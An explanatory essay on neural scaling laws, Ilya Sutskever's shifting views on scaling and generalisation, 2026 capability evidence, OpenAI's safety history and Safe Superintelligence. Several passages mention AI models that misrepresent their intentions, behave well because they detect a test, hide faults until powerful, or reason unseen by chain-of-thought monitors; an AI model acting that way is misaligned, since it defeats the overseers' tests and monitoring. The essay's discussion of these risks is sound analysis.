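GPT-3 was much like GPT-2 but had over a hundred times as many parameters, and it was better at almost everything. OpenAI's researchers had good reason to expect this, because scaling (increasing parameters, data and compute together) had been lowering the loss of language models at a steady rate.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured that rate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and found that, if they divided the compute well between a larger network and more text, the loss followed a simple rule:

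loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Each further 21% cut requires another hundredfold increase. Some of the trends measured in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that after the scaling laws and GPT-3, "suddenly everyone realized we should scale". He said companies liked the idea because it carried little risk. More compute and data would reliably produce a better model, while a team of researchers might come up with nothing. In 2022, he had told Clearer Thinking that the field took so long to notice the benefits of scaling because researchers found collecting data dull. They kept testing new methods on the same old datasets, where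 a larger network did little better because it had no extra data to learn from.

### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on size. With ten times the compute, they would make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They fitted this formula to their experiments:

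loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters^0.34 + 411 / tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The other two terms are the costs of having too few parameters and too little text. DeepMind had already built a large model called Gopher, and Hoffmann's team spent roughly the same compute on a smaller one, Chinchilla, with much more text. The formula gives these losses, each rounded separately:

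| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on nearly all the tests. Like Gopher, GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty. Training on more text per parameter reduced the compute needed to improve models in the short run, but it also meant that developers would run short of text sooner.

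### From loss to abilities

AGI does not appear in either formula. If a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 2.5 to 2.0, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 8% to 14%. Because this is an average over all tokens, it doesn't show whether the model got better at predicting commas or at solving murder mysteries.

Abilities can also appear much more suddenly than the loss falls. Suppose a calculation has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time reaches the correct answer in 4% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so in 74%. Anyone who looked only at final answers would think the second model had acquired a new skill. To forecast AGI from a scaling law, you would need to know how loss relates to each ability AGI requires, which nobody had measured.

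### Sutskever's changing view

Sutskever never said in these interviews that scale alone would be enough for AGI. In October 2022 he told Clearer Thinking it was "undeniable that we will go extremely far", but that some gaps would probably remain. He was already bothered that GPT-3 could talk about nearly any subject, while a person knows far fewer subjects but knows them much more deeply. He expected later models to gain depth, but the difference seemed to him almost one of kind rather than degree.

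In March 2023 he told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was quite likely not the final form of AGI. He expected its successor to combine ideas from the past. He also expected developers to one day run out of text for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of data. He thought plenty was still left.

He put this more strongly in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which was honouring his ten-year-old translation paper. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", since compute kept growing but data did not, because "we have but one internet". He showed a graph of brain size against body size, on which human ancestors followed a steeper line than other mammals. He took this as a sign that evolution had found a different way to scale, and that AI researchers might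 too.

In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling, which he dated from about 2020, was giving way to another age of research, "just with big computers". He said a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

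His main reason was generalisation, which means doing well on cases unlike those seen in training. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when you point that out, it brings back the first. Yet the same model does very well on hard programming tests. He compared it to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies were training models like the first student, partly because they chose practice problems that resembled the tests.

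Sutskever thought reinforcement learning was part of the problem, because a model usually gets no reward until the end of a long attempt. A value function would help by estimating how well the attempt is going while it is still under way. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. But he thought a value function would only make training faster, and that the gap in generalisation was a more basic problem.

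Patel asked whether evolution might explain why people learn so quickly. Sutskever agreed that it might for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he concluded that people must have a better way of learning. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because evolution could have produced general abilities, such as planning or handling symbols, that people later put to new uses.

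In 2022 Sutskever described research in which it took an artificial network with about 100,000 connections to imitate one biological neuron. If the brain needs all that activity, having more compute may be another reason people learn better, which would favour scale. He told Clearer Thinking that year that any advantage of the brain was probably a matter of degree. In 2025 he still thought neurons might do more than we realise, but he treated this as a possible complication and favoured finding a new principle of learning.

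By then Sutskever was running Safe Superintelligence, with his own and his investors' money at stake. The company had much less compute than its rivals, so he had an obvious interest in saying that ideas mattered more than scale. He told Patel that AlexNet had needed two graphics chips and the first transformers no more than 64, and that his rivals spent much of their money on running products. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion Sutskever's company had raised in total. He also pointed out that people were convinced by the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed.

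His vested interest is a reason to check the argument, but it can't fully explain his view. He was already predicting that the data would run out, and doubting that the existing approach was AGI's final form, while he was chief scientist of the company that had gained most from scaling.

### The evidence from 2026

Progress did not slow in the following year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

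The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Sutskever had not said how soon gains from current methods would fade, so one good year doesn't refute him. But if those methods were already close to their limit, progress should have been slowing by then.

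These results do not show how much of the progress came from scale. To find out, you would have to train models by the same method with different amounts of compute, as Kaplan and Hoffmann did. METR and Epoch AI test finished products, and between products a developer may enlarge the network, choose better data, add reinforcement learning and let the model reason for longer before it answers. Companies seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to separate these effects.

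It isn't clear what should count as scale. Sutskever had heard that by late 2025 companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He asked Patel about developers who find a more productive way to use the same chips: "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, comes closer to separating the causes. Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracked improvements in pre-training. So pre-training was still making models more capable nearly two years after Sutskever had predicted its end. But better data or a better design can also improve pre-training, so this doesn't prove that size was responsible.

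Sutskever could also object that METR and Epoch AI rely on tests, and that he found good test results misleading. This objection became weaker in 2026, when AI solved open mathematical problems. No company could have trained its models on the answers, because nobody had them. But a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

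### Safety while he was at OpenAI

Sutskever said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2022 that OpenAI's founders had sensed from the beginning that AI could become dangerous. The host, Spencer Greenberg, listed three kinds of danger: harm from existing systems, such as spam and racial bias; AI that gives one group power over everyone else; and an uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at most intellectual work. Sutskever called all three "extremely valid".

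To limit misuse, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service, where staff could monitor customers' use and forbid some of it. They had expected propaganda to be a major problem but found none when they looked. Sutskever guessed that governments could still hire people cheaply enough to write it. But OpenAI could see only its own customers, and he accepted that other companies would soon have similar models.

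Sutskever thought AI would tend to concentrate power, because the most capable systems need the largest computers. At first he hoped to prevent this by publishing OpenAI's work for anyone to use, but he came to think the models would be too powerful to give away. He also defended OpenAI's cap on investors' profits as a way to let it grow more slowly if it chose to. He did not think stopping was an option, since "it's not possible to not build AI". He saw a pretty good chance that Western companies would cooperate as AI became more capable.

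By 2023 he was talking more about alignment, making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. He told Patel that no single method would be enough, and that developers should search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves and use a small, well-understood network to study the inside of a large one. Each would lower the risk. If three checks each missed a dangerous model 10% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in a thousand.

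But their failures might well be related. Sutskever warned that year against underestimating how hard it would be to align models that are smarter than us and can misrepresent their intentions. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test could pass many tests the same way. This is why he also wanted researchers to look inside the network.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. People would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the team studied a small version of the problem, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. Collin Burns and colleagues, including Sutskever, described the results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on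 labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including the labels that were wrong.

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and GPT-4 scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. GPT-4 has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. On ordinary language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap. It recovered much less at judging which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. As far as anyone knew, GPT-4 was not trying to deceive its supervisor, so the experiment did not test the danger Sutskever had warned about.

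### His departure from OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and three other board members removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) blames shareholders for the attempt, but the board belonged to the nonprofit and did not answer to shareholders, so the four could dismiss him without asking Microsoft. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. Sutskever apologised for his part and signed their letter calling on the board to resign, and Altman returned within days.

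The board's stated reason for removing Altman was that he had not been honest with it, and Sutskever had compiled a long file accusing him of lying. Sutskever was also reportedly worried that OpenAI was neglecting safety. The two complaints are related, because a board can't oversee safety if it doesn't trust what the chief executive says. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) oversimplifies the quarrel by describing it as ideological, with Sutskever wanting safer, slower development and Altman wanting a business.

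Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike left too, writing that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year after it started.

### Safe Superintelligence and gradual release

The next month Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Fortune (2024) reported that they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". The company would sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever meant "safe like nuclear safety" rather than the moderation of offensive content that internet companies call safety.

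By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about waiting. He told Patel that staying out of the market still helped a company avoid a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, but he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He said people can't easily imagine a system much more powerful than any they have used, and that reading an essay about one helps far less than seeing it work. He thought this was true even of most AI researchers. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would start to cooperate.

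Patel gave a different argument for gradual release, that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence gradually. He pictured it as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so it would go through trial and error at work. Gradual release helps with faults that show up early and do limited damage, but a model that hides its intentions might show no faults until it is powerful.

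Sutskever also intends his work on generalisation to help with safety. He suggested that alignment is hard because models are unreliable both at learning human values and at pursuing them, and that both problems could be failures of generalisation. If so, a model that learned more as people do might also be easier to align. But it could equally well learn deception faster, and he said it was still impossible to know the effects of much better generalisation.

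Outsiders have had little chance to judge his research. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in Safe Superintelligence after "rare access" to its work, and that the startup's compute would grow about tenfold. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits what he said in 2025, since he had never objected to scaling a good idea. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quoted him as saying that the research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". Verdict cited a Bloomberg report that the investment was worth $5 billion. The investment shows real confidence in the company, though NVIDIA will also be supplying its chips.

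In August, Globes reported that one of the company's investors had said its first model was days away, but none appeared. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* later put the chance of the company showing anything in 2026 at 8%, and noted that it had released no model, product or paper in more than two years. NVIDIA's announcement still described it as a "straight-shot" lab with a single product, a safe superintelligence. Sutskever's change of mind about gradual release has not yet led to any public change in the company's plans.

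Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for superintelligent AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He thought this would be easier than making it care only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient and would use its model of itself to understand others, as he believes people do. This assumes that such an AI would have feelings, but nobody knows whether it would. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about all of them might not put people first. Sutskever conceded that caring about all sentient life might not be the best criterion.

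He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, perhaps by agreement, because a powerful enough system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim could produce results we dislike. He did not know how to achieve such a cap. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wanted something similar a year later. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence could become, with safeguards in place before each step up.
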